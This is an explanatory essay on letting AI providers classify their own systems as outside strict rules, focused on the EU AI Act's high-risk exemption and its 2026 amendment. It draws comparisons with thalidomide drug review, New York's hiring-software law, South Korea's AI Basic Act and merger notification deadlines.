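# Self-classification and tacit regulator approval as a gate for risky AI systems

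## What self-classification with tacit approval means

Governments make firms ask permission before many kinds of activity, from opening a mine to selling a medicine. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises its members on regulation, describes such permits as a "go or don't go" process, in which officials either let the activity start or block it. Much other regulation lets firms start without asking permission and relies on inspectors and courts to deal with those that break the rules.

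Self-classification with tacit approval lets a firm that thinks its product falls outside a strictly regulated category tell the regulator so and go ahead unless the regulator objects by a deadline. Self-classification is the firm's own decision about whether its product falls inside the category. Tacit approval, which lawyers also call deemed approval or positive silence, is the permission that arises when the deadline passes without an objection. The European Parliament proposed a gate of this kind in 2023 for its draft of the AI Act. According to Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act proposed by the European Parliament*, a provider (the Act's word for whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market) would have sent the national authority a "reasoned notification" if it judged that a system on the high-risk list posed no significant risk.

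### One product under four arrangements

Suppose a firm builds software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for an employer. Suppose also that hiring software must follow strict rules on testing and human oversight if it poses a significant risk to the people it ranks. The firm thinks the rules should not apply to its software because a recruiter reads every application and uses the ranking only to decide which to read first.

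Under prior approval, the firm applies, files its evidence and sells nothing until the regulator agrees. If the regulator is busy, the firm waits.

Under a notify-and-wait arrangement, the firm sends the regulator its reasons and holds the software back for a fixed period, say ninety days. If the regulator objects within that time, the software stays off the market or comes under the strict rules. Otherwise, the firm can start selling on day ninety-one.

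Under notify and proceed, the firm doesn't have to wait. It files the same reasons and can start selling the same day. Officials may read the filing a week or three years later, when employers are already using the product. European AI law is now closest to this model. According to the legal bulletin *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider that judges a listed system not to be high-risk must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, but the Parliament and the member states restored it and simplified the information required.

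The last arrangement is self-exemption without notice, in which the firm decides that the rules do not cover its software and tells no one, though it may write a memo for its own files. Officials learn of the product from a complaint or a newspaper, or not at all.

### The parts of notify and wait

Notify and wait has the most moving parts, and laws differ on every one of them.

A category such as hiring software is easy to recognise, but deciding whether a particular product poses a significant risk takes judgement. Under self-classification, the firm makes that judgement, and it has a financial interest in the answer. It may argue that the risk is low because a recruiter reads every application. That may be true in the sales demonstration but false at an employer who receives four thousand applications and reads the top fifty.

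The notice is the filing in which the firm tells the regulator about its product and how it classified the product's risk. It may be a form with a single checkbox or a thick file of test results. The difference matters because officials who receive only the firm's conclusion have nothing to check it against.

The regulator then has a fixed review period in which it may object, which usually starts only when the paperwork is complete. De Graaf and Hoogstra's *Silence is Golden?* (2013) explains that this is the rule in the EU's Services Directive, a 2006 law meant to make it easier for service businesses to set up in other member states. *Tacit consent*, a guide for applicants from Knowsley Council, an English local authority, sets the same condition and counts the fee as part of the paperwork.

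The default is the legal result if the deadline passes without a decision. Under the Services Directive, the applicant then has permission, unless the member state can justify a different arrangement. Many legal systems have long had the opposite default, tacit refusal. This is less harsh than it sounds, because the applicant can challenge the refusal in court, and the interest that the permit protects is not harmed in the meantime. Spain made tacit approval its general rule in the 1990s, but de Graaf and Hoogstra report that the rule had so many exceptions that silence more often meant refusal in practice.

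Regulators can often "stop the clock" by pausing or restarting the review period, usually by asking for more information. Whether the gate works may depend on how freely they can do this. The Services Directive allows a single extension, only for complex applications, and the authority must give its reasons before the original period ends. American drug law before 1962 gave officials much more room, which let the Food and Drug Administration delay approval of thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more information.

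Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug in the United States took effect automatically after sixty days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act. In September 1960 the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries, and assigned it to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined about a month earlier. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research. She returned the application as incomplete within the sixty days, as the agency's historian John Swann recounts in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. She kept asking for evidence, and the clock restarted several times, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). The company complained to her superior. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia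 independently traced clusters of severe birth defects to the drug, which caused 8,000 to 10,000 such cases worldwide.

If Kelsey had let the file sit, thalidomide would have gone on sale in the United States around November 1960. A good decision was still possible under tacit approval, but it depended on a reviewer who read the file and could keep restarting the clock. If she had been allowed only one extension, she would have needed other grounds to delay approval for over a year. The drug also reached patients through investigational use. The company had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigation", where the FDA had assumed a few dozen, and they gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients. Swann counts about 17 affected newborns in the United States, about ten of them from this distribution.

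In 1962, Congress moved the FDA from notify and wait to prior approval. As Clarke describes in *50 Years Ago*, the FDA then had 180 days to evaluate an application, and no new drug could go on sale without the agency's affirmative decision.

The regulator may still be able to challenge the classification, fine the firm or reverse the approval after the deadline. For the ranking software, this might mean ordering its withdrawal from two hundred employers, which is harder to carry out than an objection before the first sale. The stronger this later power is, the less tacit approval is worth to the firm. If officials can reopen the matter whenever they like, their silence gives the firm little more than a head start.

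### Two kinds of error, and how the default chooses between them

A regulator makes a wrong clearance when it lets a harmful product through, and a wrong hold when it stops or delays a harmless one. If the ranking software pushes older applicants down the list unnoticed, letting it onto the market is a wrong clearance. If the software is fair and useful, keeping it off the market for a year while employers go on sifting applications badly by hand is a wrong hold.

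*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007), a study of American drug approvals, calls these Type I and Type II errors, as statisticians do, and gives a drug as an example of each. Merck withdrew the arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist suggested that its use in place of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. Critics who think the agency is too slow point to beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. One critic estimated that the delay of a single beta-blocker caused over 10,000 deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting note that this estimate lacked rigorous statistics and that they knew of no replication. Such estimates are hard to make rigorous because nobody keeps a register of the people a missing product would have helped, whereas those hurt by a bad product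 can sometimes be counted.

If a regulator's staff can read only a fifth of the notices before the deadlines, the default rule determines what happens to the rest. Where silence counts as approval, all the unread products go on sale, including harmful ones that should have been stopped. If silence counted as refusal instead, the same products would stay off the market, including harmless ones that should have been cleared.

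Patents offer some evidence for this. An American patent examiner must grant an application unless she sets out grounds for refusing it, so granting is the easier choice when she runs short of time. The Patent Office gives examiners less time per application as it promotes them. For artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through these promotions. As examination time roughly halved, grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to write. Owners were less likely to renew the resulting patents, and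 other inventors cited them less.

The study separates the effect of examiners' time from that of their experience well, because examiners are not all promoted after the same number of years and supervisors generally assign applications at random. It is limited evidence about tacit approval, because no patent is granted by silence. It shows only that hurried reviewers tend towards the outcome that takes less work. The inference that the extra patents were invalid also assumes that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average.

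Critics argue that regulators who must explicitly approve products tend to hold back too many. A critic writing for the Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, argued that gatekeepers prefer to err by holding a product back because such mistakes are "usually a media non-event", and because drug companies hesitate to antagonise the FDA by complaining. This argument is about officials' careers, so if it is right, it applies to well-staffed agencies too.

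| Arrangement | What the regulator receives | What silence means | Likelier error when staff are few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A full application | The firm keeps waiting | Wrong hold |
| Notify and wait | A notice, before sale | The firm may sell | Wrong clearance |
| Notify and proceed | A notice, as sales begin | Sales continue | Wrong clearance, with a record |
| Self-exemption without notice | Nothing | Sales continue | Wrong clearance, with no record |

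### Why legislatures choose such gates, and why others doubt them

Most arguments for tacit approval are about delay. The European Commission proposed it for services, citing the delays, costs and discouraging effects of permit procedures. The Polish government's *Silent approval procedure* justifies a recent reform on the grounds that businesses had to wait for a formal decision even in straightforward cases. Mondaq's *Thailand drafts reforms to cut administrative inaction* says a similar draft Thai rule "shifts the costs of delay from businesses to the bureaucracy".

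Deadlines also give legislators some control over expert agencies, whose decisions they can seldom write in advance. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines modestly speed up American agencies. They warned that a deadline pulls staff away from work that has none, and that rushed decisions may be worse.

Self-classification addresses the shortage of regulatory staff. If every piece of hiring software needed prior approval, officials would spend much of their time on harmless products. The OECD's *Licensing and Permitting* advises governments to require permits only where the potential damage is significant and irreversible. When firms classify their own systems, officials can concentrate on choosing which few notices to examine closely.

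Critics of the Services Directive warned that tacit approval could endanger safety and public health, and that permit holders would struggle to prove they had a permit that was never written down. De Graaf and Hoogstra raise a more basic objection. Legislators create a permit because someone ought to weigh the public interest before the activity starts, and when a regulator's silence counts as permission, nobody has weighed it. De Graaf and Hoogstra also point out that the directive lets member states keep a permit scheme only for overriding reasons of public interest, yet the same reasons justify an exception from tacit approval. A government could therefore argue that every permit scheme it may keep qualifies for the exception. Other lawyers reply that the tests differ, because a permit scheme can be necessary for some purpose even if an occasional tacit approval would not defeat that purpose.

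Governments often decide by subject where tacit approval applies. Knowsley Council applies tacit consent to all applications except those that could affect public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment. A tacit-approval gate for risky AI would cover the kind of product that such exceptions exclude.

The other doubt is that the firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm gains *x*, the quality of its product, if the regulator approves it, while the regulator gains only *x* − *k*, where *k* is how much higher its standard is. Ignoring the costs of testing and filing, the firm wants to sell any product with *x* above zero, and the regulator wants only those with *x* above *k*. The firm starts with a better estimate of *x*, and both sides see the results of any experiments it runs. Carpenter and Ting conclude that the regulator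 can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard. The regulator in their model reads every submission, whereas under tacit approval some submissions also go unread.

Firms can also exploit the way a rule measures compliance. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a theoretical paper on rules that neither admit non-compliant providers nor exclude compliant ones, firms can game requirements on the worst-served group by randomising. For example, suppose the ranking software must be 75 per cent accurate for every age group, and the firm has two versions. One is 95 per cent accurate for younger applicants and 65 per cent for older ones, and the other is the reverse. Each version fails, but if the firm switches between them at random, a test of the whole service finds about 80 per cent accuracy for both groups.

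With AI, regulators may not know what to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) deals with systems that companies use only in-house. To show that a law covers such a system, officials need facts such as its capabilities and the computing power used to train it, but they often cannot compel a company to hand over those facts until they have shown that the law applies.

For the most advanced AI models, self-classification can involve capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a framework built on such levels. A developer that judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold is self-classifying.

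Regulators using such a gate have few staff and know less than the firms, so any assessment of it should ask what got through, what was caught, and how anyone knows. The last question is often the hardest to answer. Someone can check a notice years later against what the product did, but a firm that exempted itself and told no one leaves no record to check. A low count of known failures may therefore mean only that nobody was in a position to count them.

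## The EU AI Act's exemption for systems their providers judge not high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets providers exempt their own systems from its rules for high-risk AI without waiting to see whether a regulator objects. The European Commission drafts EU laws, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each amend the draft and then negotiate a common text. Parliament's amendments would have required providers to notify a regulator, which would have had three months to object, but this requirement was dropped in the negotiations.

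The Act keeps its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products such as medical devices or lifts. Others are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing. The exemption applies only to this second group.

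### Parliament's notice and its three months

The Commission's draft of April 2021 made every system with a use listed in Annex III high-risk, so a provider only had to work out whether its system was on the list. This was simple, but it covered a lot of routine software. For example, a program that converts CVs into a common format would have been high-risk, just like one that ranks applicants, because both are used in recruitment.

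The Council narrowed the proposed high-risk category in December 2022 by leaving out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision. The European Parliament went further in the version it adopted on 14 June 2023, under which a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to send a reasoned notification to the national supervisory authority or, if it meant to sell in two or more member states, to a new EU body, the AI Office. The authority would then have three months to reply if it thought the provider had misclassified the system.

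The amendments do not grant permission when three months pass without an objection, though the procedure resembles tacit approval. They also do not forbid the provider to sell the system before the three months end. The only penalty attached to the deadline is a fine for providers that both misclassify a system and put it on the market before the deadline for objections.

Suppose the maker of the applicant-ranking software from the previous section notifies the authority on 1 March, so that the authority has until 1 June to object. If the maker starts selling in April, it faces a fine for the April sales if its classification is wrong, and none if it is right. If it waits until June and hears nothing, it escapes that fine even if its classification was wrong. The authority's silence protected a provider from that fine but did not establish that the software was low-risk, because Parliament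 expressly kept the authorities' separate power to act against systems that turn out to present a risk.

A provider confident in its classification therefore did not have to wait the three months, while an unsure one had good reason to. This is a clever design because the firms with doubts are the ones that wait. But it works only if firms expect the authority to discover early sales of misclassified products, which is harder when a firm sends no notice.

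Parliament's text also did not list what a reasoned notification had to contain, or let the authority pause the deadline to ask for more test results. An official who wanted them would have had to object on the evidence already available or let the deadline pass. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly delaying the deadline to ask for more evidence. The text also left unclear which country's authority should answer a notification sent to the AI Office.

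One amendment would have required each national authority to report every year how many notifications it had received, which high-risk areas they concerned and what it had decided. Anyone could then have compared the number of notifications with the number of objections. That would have helped in judging such gates, although the figures would not have shown how many notifications officials had read.

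### How the notice disappeared

On 7 September 2023, 118 civil society organisations asked the legislators to return to the Commission's list. Their joint statement, Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, objected to self-classification in both the Council's and Parliament's versions. The signatories complained that a company subject to the law could "unilaterally decide whether or not it should apply to them". They predicted, without giving staffing figures, that authorities would lack the resources to monitor these self-assessments. They also predicted that unscrupulous developers would gain an advantage over responsible ones.

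The Council's Spanish presidency set out a compromise on 25 September in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the member states' ambassadors. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could conclude otherwise by assessing its own system against three criteria. For "traceability and oversight", the provider would have to keep the assessment, produce it on request and register the system in a database. Authorities could run random checks and order corrections. The compromise dropped Parliament's notice and its three-month deadline. Parliament still wanted looser criteria, to give providers more freedom to decide.

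The presidency gave no reason for dropping the notice. A likely reason is that each notice would have given officials a deadline, whereas they can review a database entry when they have time.

Talks on 2 and 3 October failed to settle the matter. Press reports then described a negative legal opinion on the exemptions from Parliament's own lawyers; the Portuguese consumer-law association apDC reposted one of these reports as *AI Act* (2023). The lawyers had doubts, but Parliament had not taken a legal position. *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (Schmalenberger, 2023) recounts asking Parliament for the document and being told that the Legal Service had adopted no formal opinion. It had produced an informal "non-paper", dated 13 October 2023, on the classification articles and Annex III, which Parliament then published.

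The lead members of Parliament kept the exemptions anyway. Digital Watch's *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns* describes their revised version, which was already close in outline to the final law. It set out four grounds for exemption, kept systems that profile individuals in the high-risk category, and let authorities fine providers for misclassifying their systems.

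There is a good case for some exemption. Two programs with the same listed use can do very different things, and full compliance for a CV formatter would cost money and protect nobody. The critics' best point is about who should apply the exemption. If Annex III is too broad, that is a reason to exempt narrow tools, but a much weaker reason to let providers decide that their own tools are narrow, with no deadline for anyone to disagree. Parliament's June text at least tried to separate whether narrow tools should be exempt from who decides which tools are narrow.

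### The exemption as enacted

Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to *ToC of AI Act Final version* (2024). Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it has no material influence on the decision. The provider can rely on any one of four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
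- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An example is software that flags a teacher whose marks have drifted from the usual pattern.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing the files.

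The one exception is a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including performance at work.

The ranking software cannot use the exemption because scoring applicants on how well they would do a job counts as profiling. It might otherwise have met the last condition, since a recruiter reads every application and the ranking is only preparatory. A tool that only translates applicants' CVs can still qualify. For hiring and credit scoring, the profiling exception probably restricts providers more than Parliament's notice would have, because they do not get to decide the vague question of whether a risk is "significant". Providers still decide initially whether their software profiles anyone.

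Articles 6(4) and 49(2) require the provider to document its assessment and to register. It must give the assessment to a national authority on request. The provider can start selling the day it registers. The authority has no review period, so its silence has no legal effect.

Any control comes later, under Article 80. If a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) has sufficient reason to think that a provider has misclassified a system, it evaluates the system. If it finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to comply within a set time. A provider faces a fine if it ignores the order or if it misclassified the system to get around the rules. Under Article 99, fines for breaching the duties on high-risk systems go up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

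Under Parliament's 2023 text, a provider that misclassified its system as not high-risk and sold it early would have been fined regardless of intent. Under the enacted rule, a provider that misclassified its system in good faith gets time to comply. This is fairer to small companies interpreting a difficult law for the first time. But a firm that has documented a plausible justification also risks little by classifying its own product as not high-risk, since an authority that wants to fine it for that decision has to show that it meant to evade the law.

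Providers can also avoid the high-risk requirements by concluding that their system is not on the Annex III list at all. This leaves less of a record than claiming the exemption, which requires a provider to document its assessment and register the system. For example, the maker of a general writing assistant that some employers use to compare job candidates can say that it never intended the product for hiring. If that is right, it does not have to do either.

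The Commission's guidelines on classification address this point. The Act required them by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026), but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, and took comments on it until 23 June (Osborne Clarke, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as in effect presuming that a broadly marketed multi-purpose system has high-risk purposes unless the provider has clearly and consistently excluded them across its documents. A line in the terms of service may not be enough for a company whose marketing mentions recruitment. If the presumption survives into the final text and is enforced, it would close much of the second exit.

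The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, warned that several examples in the European Commission's draft guidance could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. Where examples conflict, a provider can pick the one that suits it.

### A review clock for tests

The Act uses tacit approval in one place, for testing high-risk systems on real people before they go on sale. According to a Council of the European Union note of 17 October 2023, the governments had wanted a provider to be able to submit a testing plan and go ahead if the authority did not object within 30 days. The presidency then proposed requiring the authority's approval, which would be assumed if the authority did not answer within 45 days. The final Act keeps the presidency's structure but shortens the deadline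 to 30 days, and it makes an exception where national law does not recognise tacit approval.

Under the October draft, tests that went ahead by tacit approval were still subject to safeguards. A test could last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants had to give informed consent, except in some police uses, and could withdraw at any time. It had to be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. Authorities could inspect without warning.

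If a provider of recruitment software accepts that the software is high-risk and wants to test it on 300 consenting applicants, it must submit a plan and wait up to 30 days. If it decides the software is exempt, it can register and start selling to employers across the Union the same day. The wait has some logic, because the provider has itself said the system is high-risk, but it makes the strength of the check depend on the provider's own classification.

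### What the 2026 amendment took out of the register

The registration duty was challenged before it applied to anyone. In October 2025, EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), an industry paper, argued that a provider should not have to register a system the law exempts, and called for Article 49(2) to be deleted. A month later, the European Commission proposed the deletion in a package of changes to the AI Act, describing registration as a "disproportionate compliance burden" for systems that pose no significant risk. Commission slides published by the Council of the European Union call the burden "not justified".

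This argument assumes that the systems are low-risk, which is the judgement registration exists to check. The makers reach that judgement themselves, and others find out about it through the register. The Commission also offered little evidence on cost. It estimated savings of between €297.2 million and €433.2 million for the whole package, and its explanatory memorandum did not give a separate figure for registration.

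When Parliament and the Council restored the duty to register, they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the recitals of the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also shortened the registration form. It deleted points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII, which sets out what a self-exempting provider must enter in the database.

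The registration entry no longer includes point 7, a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, or point 9, the list of member states where the provider sells the system. It still lists the provider's details, the system's name and intended purpose, whether it is still on the market, and which of the four conditions the provider relies on. A journalist or competitor looking up a recruitment tool can see that its provider considers it preparatory, but not why. An official in Lisbon can no longer tell from the entry whether anyone sells the system in Portugal.

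Dropping the summary of grounds and the countries of sale from the public register appears to save providers little. They must still write a full assessment before sale, which they could summarise in a few sentences, and they presumably know where they sell. The summary helped authorities with few staff decide which files to request, because a weak reason could point them to a doubtful classification. They can still demand the full assessment, but they now have less information for choosing whose to demand. Little was lost for police, migration and border systems, whose entries are in a closed part of the database and never included the condition for exemption or the grounds.

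| Version | What a self-exempting provider does before sale | Effect of the regulator's silence | Later power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, 2021 | No exemption available | None | Order correction, fine |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Sends the authority its reasons | After three months, no fine for early sale | Act against systems that present a risk |
| Act as passed, 2024 | Documents its assessment, registers with a summary of its grounds | None, and sale can start at once | Ask for the assessment, re-evaluate, order correction, fine |
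| Commission proposal, 2025 | Documents its assessment | None, and sale can start at once | As in 2024 |
| Act as amended, 2026 | Documents its assessment, registers without the grounds | None, and sale can start at once | As in 2024 |

The amendment also postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules don't apply to a system already on the market before the new date unless its provider later makes significant changes to its design, though providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the recitals, if one unit was lawfully sold before the date, later units of the same type and model are also outside the rules as long as the design stays the same. A provider that starts selling a high-risk recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore be free of the high-risk duties for years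 without claiming an exemption.

### Who would check

The 118 organisations' forecast about resources has held up well so far. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the Act, and many were late. The legislators cited these delays and missing technical standards among their reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

Figures for national staffing are scarce. The closest benchmark is the Commission's 2021 estimate that each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, depending on its existing resources. Even 25 people would have to cover every listed use in a country, from exam marking to border control, and handle complaints as well. At the low end, one person would have to review every claim to the exemption.

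The AI Office in Brussels is larger, with more than 125 staff in 2025 according to the Commission, but they also work on research policy, promoting AI and the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment expands the Office's role in checking systems. It now has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group, and of systems within very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, police and border authorities, and financial institutions. If the developer of a chatbot model also sells a hiring tool built on it and declares the tool exempt, it is up to the Office to challenge the exemption.

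In November 2025 the European Commission estimated that its new tasks, which included running a test environment for companies, would take 53 full-time posts, 15 filled by moving existing staff and 38 by hiring. The Commission's slides list "lack of technical experts" among the problems with supervision. The legislators responded with a new provision that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the funding to be decided in the EU's budget process.

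A national authority that suspects a provider that the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to step in, but must give reasons. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act. This is the closest the amended Act comes to a deadline on a disputed classification. The deadline covers only the Office's reply to the national authority. The product stays on sale in the meantime, and the Act sets no consequence if the Office replies late.

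Thin staffing would also have weakened the notification procedure that Parliament proposed. A national office of five people with a few hundred notifications would have let most of the deadlines to object pass. But the authority would have received every provider's reasons without having to ask, and could have published a yearly count of notifications.

### What firms do when they classify themselves

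Nobody can yet measure how providers use the exemption, because the rules do not apply until December 2027. There is related evidence on whether firms can classify their systems at all, and on what happens when they are left to do so themselves.

In March 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, published a study classifying 106 AI systems used in business under the draft Act. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as not high-risk, and could not determine the status of the remaining 40 per cent. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, compared with the 5 to 15 per cent the Commission had assumed in its impact assessment. The unclear cases were in areas such as employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety.

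The study came before the four conditions, the profiling exception and the draft guidelines, which should have made some of those cases easier to classify. Its systems were also not a random sample of what European firms use. Still, the people classifying them were trying to get the answer right and had no product to sell, and they could not decide on two systems in five. A provider facing the same ambiguity can choose the reading that saves it money and have an honest argument for it. A regulator with a review deadline would have faced the same ambiguity, with three months to resolve it.

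New York City's law on hiring software lets employers exempt themselves without notifying the city. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, including a person's judgement. The employer decides whether its tool meets that test, and if it decides the tool does not, it files nothing.

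*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports what 155 student investigators found when they checked 391 employers as a job applicant would. Only 18 employers, fewer than one in twenty, had posted a bias audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. An employer that posted nothing may not use an automated hiring tool, may use one but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover it, or may be breaking the law. The paper uses "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

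Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common rule of thumb for discrimination. The tools may be fair, or employers with low ratios may have found reasons to think the law didn't apply to them. Neither the study nor the city can distinguish between these explanations.

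The State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, examined enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, though they did not rule on each one. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. The low number is unsurprising, because applicants who never learn that software scored them don't know to complain.

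New York's experience is a fair warning for Europe, although the AI Act is stronger in some respects. A European provider that claims the exemption must register in a database and write an assessment, which gives officials a list of names to start from. The AI Act's fines are also much larger than New York's, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation. But a provider that decides its product was never on the Annex III list need not leave any such record, so officials have as little to go on as they do with a New York employer that posts nothing on its website.

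### Asking the ministry in South Korea

South Korea took a different approach in its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Before they offer a product, firms must review for themselves whether it is high-impact. If they are unsure, they may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm, and the ministry can consult outside experts. The implementing decree gives the ministry 30 days to answer, which can be extended.

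A firm does not have to ask the ministry, and the Act does not treat a late answer as permission. A firm that asks gets a reply it can show to customers and courts. The ministry reads only the cases that somebody found difficult, which is a sensible use of a small staff. It also builds up a set of decisions on borderline products. The European rule produces such decisions only if an authority opens an investigation.

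Requests to the ministry will tend to come from the firms that worry regulators least. A firm with a real doubt and a reputation to protect has good reason to ask, but one that has already settled on the convenient answer can only lose by asking, since the ministry may disagree in writing. The ministry will learn little about firms of the second kind unless it seeks them out. It has also said that it will hold off on fines for at least the first year, so for now a firm that guesses wrong faces little penalty for not having asked.

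## Merger notification: what happens when the waiting period runs out

Companies planning a large merger in the United States or the European Union must notify the competition authorities and wait before they combine, whereas Korean AI developers can choose whether to ask the government about a doubtful product. American officials have reviewed mergers under a deadline since 1978, and they publish yearly counts of the deals reported and investigated. Merger control therefore offers better evidence than most fields on what happens under a review deadline when the caseload grows.

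Congress created the American system in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act). Until then, companies could merge first, and the government had to sue afterwards if it objected. Representative Peter Rodino, one of the Act's sponsors, compared breaking up a merged company to trying to "unscramble an omelet". According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, courts often would not order a breakup even when the government could prove that the merger was illegal.

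### The thirty-day clock

Every notice goes to both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ). A deal generally needs a notice if it is worth more than a threshold that the FTC adjusts each year ($126.4 million from February 2025). Some deals above the threshold are exempt because the companies are small or the type of deal rarely harms competition. The buyer and seller usually both file, and the fee ranges from $30,000 to $2.39 million depending on the size of the deal.

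The system begins with self-classification, in which the companies work out for themselves whether the Act covers their deal. The Act exempts some share purchases made purely as an investment. Ryan Cohen, the chief executive of GameStop, bought shares in Wells Fargo without filing. The government alleged that he did not qualify for the exemption because he meant to influence how the bank did business, and he agreed to pay $985,320.

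After a complete filing, the companies must wait 30 days before they close the deal, or 15 days for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. If neither agency acts in that time, they may close. The penalty for breaking the rules can be up to $53,088 a day.

An agency that wants more time can extend the waiting period by issuing a "second request" for further documents and data. The agency then has another 30 days from when both companies have substantially complied, which can take many months. *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2021) describes reviews that required several terabytes of material and cost the companies millions of dollars. When the extra 30 days end, the agency must go to court if it wants to stop the deal.

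Companies often give the agencies longer than the waiting period. The FTC sued to block the $5.5 billion deal between Cintas and UniFirst, two suppliers of work uniforms, on 2 December 2026, two months after both companies certified that they had complied with their second requests (Robinson 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*). They had probably signed a timing agreement, in which the parties promise not to close for a set period while officials finish their work. Companies sign these agreements because they would rather persuade the agency than fight it in court. In July 2026 the Justice Department published a new model agreement, which Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* describes as part of an effort to focus investigations on the key issues early.

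The buyer can also restart the first 30 days by withdrawing its notice and refiling within two business days, which it may do once without paying a second fee. A buyer does this when officials still have questions on day 28 and would otherwise issue a second request. Refiling gives officials nearly 60 days in total and may spare the companies months of producing documents.

Companies may also ask for "early termination", and if the agencies see no problem with the deal, they can end the waiting period before the 30 days are up.

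If the agency takes no action during the waiting period, the ban on closing ends, but the merger has not been approved. Steptoe's *The FTC Inserts More Uncertainty Into the HSR Review Process* explains that, under the HSR Act, this inaction does not prevent the agency from challenging the deal later.

### Deemed clearance in Europe

Silence has a stronger effect in the European Union. Under Article 10(6) of the EU Merger Regulation, if the European Commission misses its deadline, the law treats the merger as approved. The Commission has 25 working days for its initial review, or 35 if the companies offer remedies or a member state asks to take over the case. If it opens an in-depth investigation, it has another 90 working days, which extensions can lengthen to 125.

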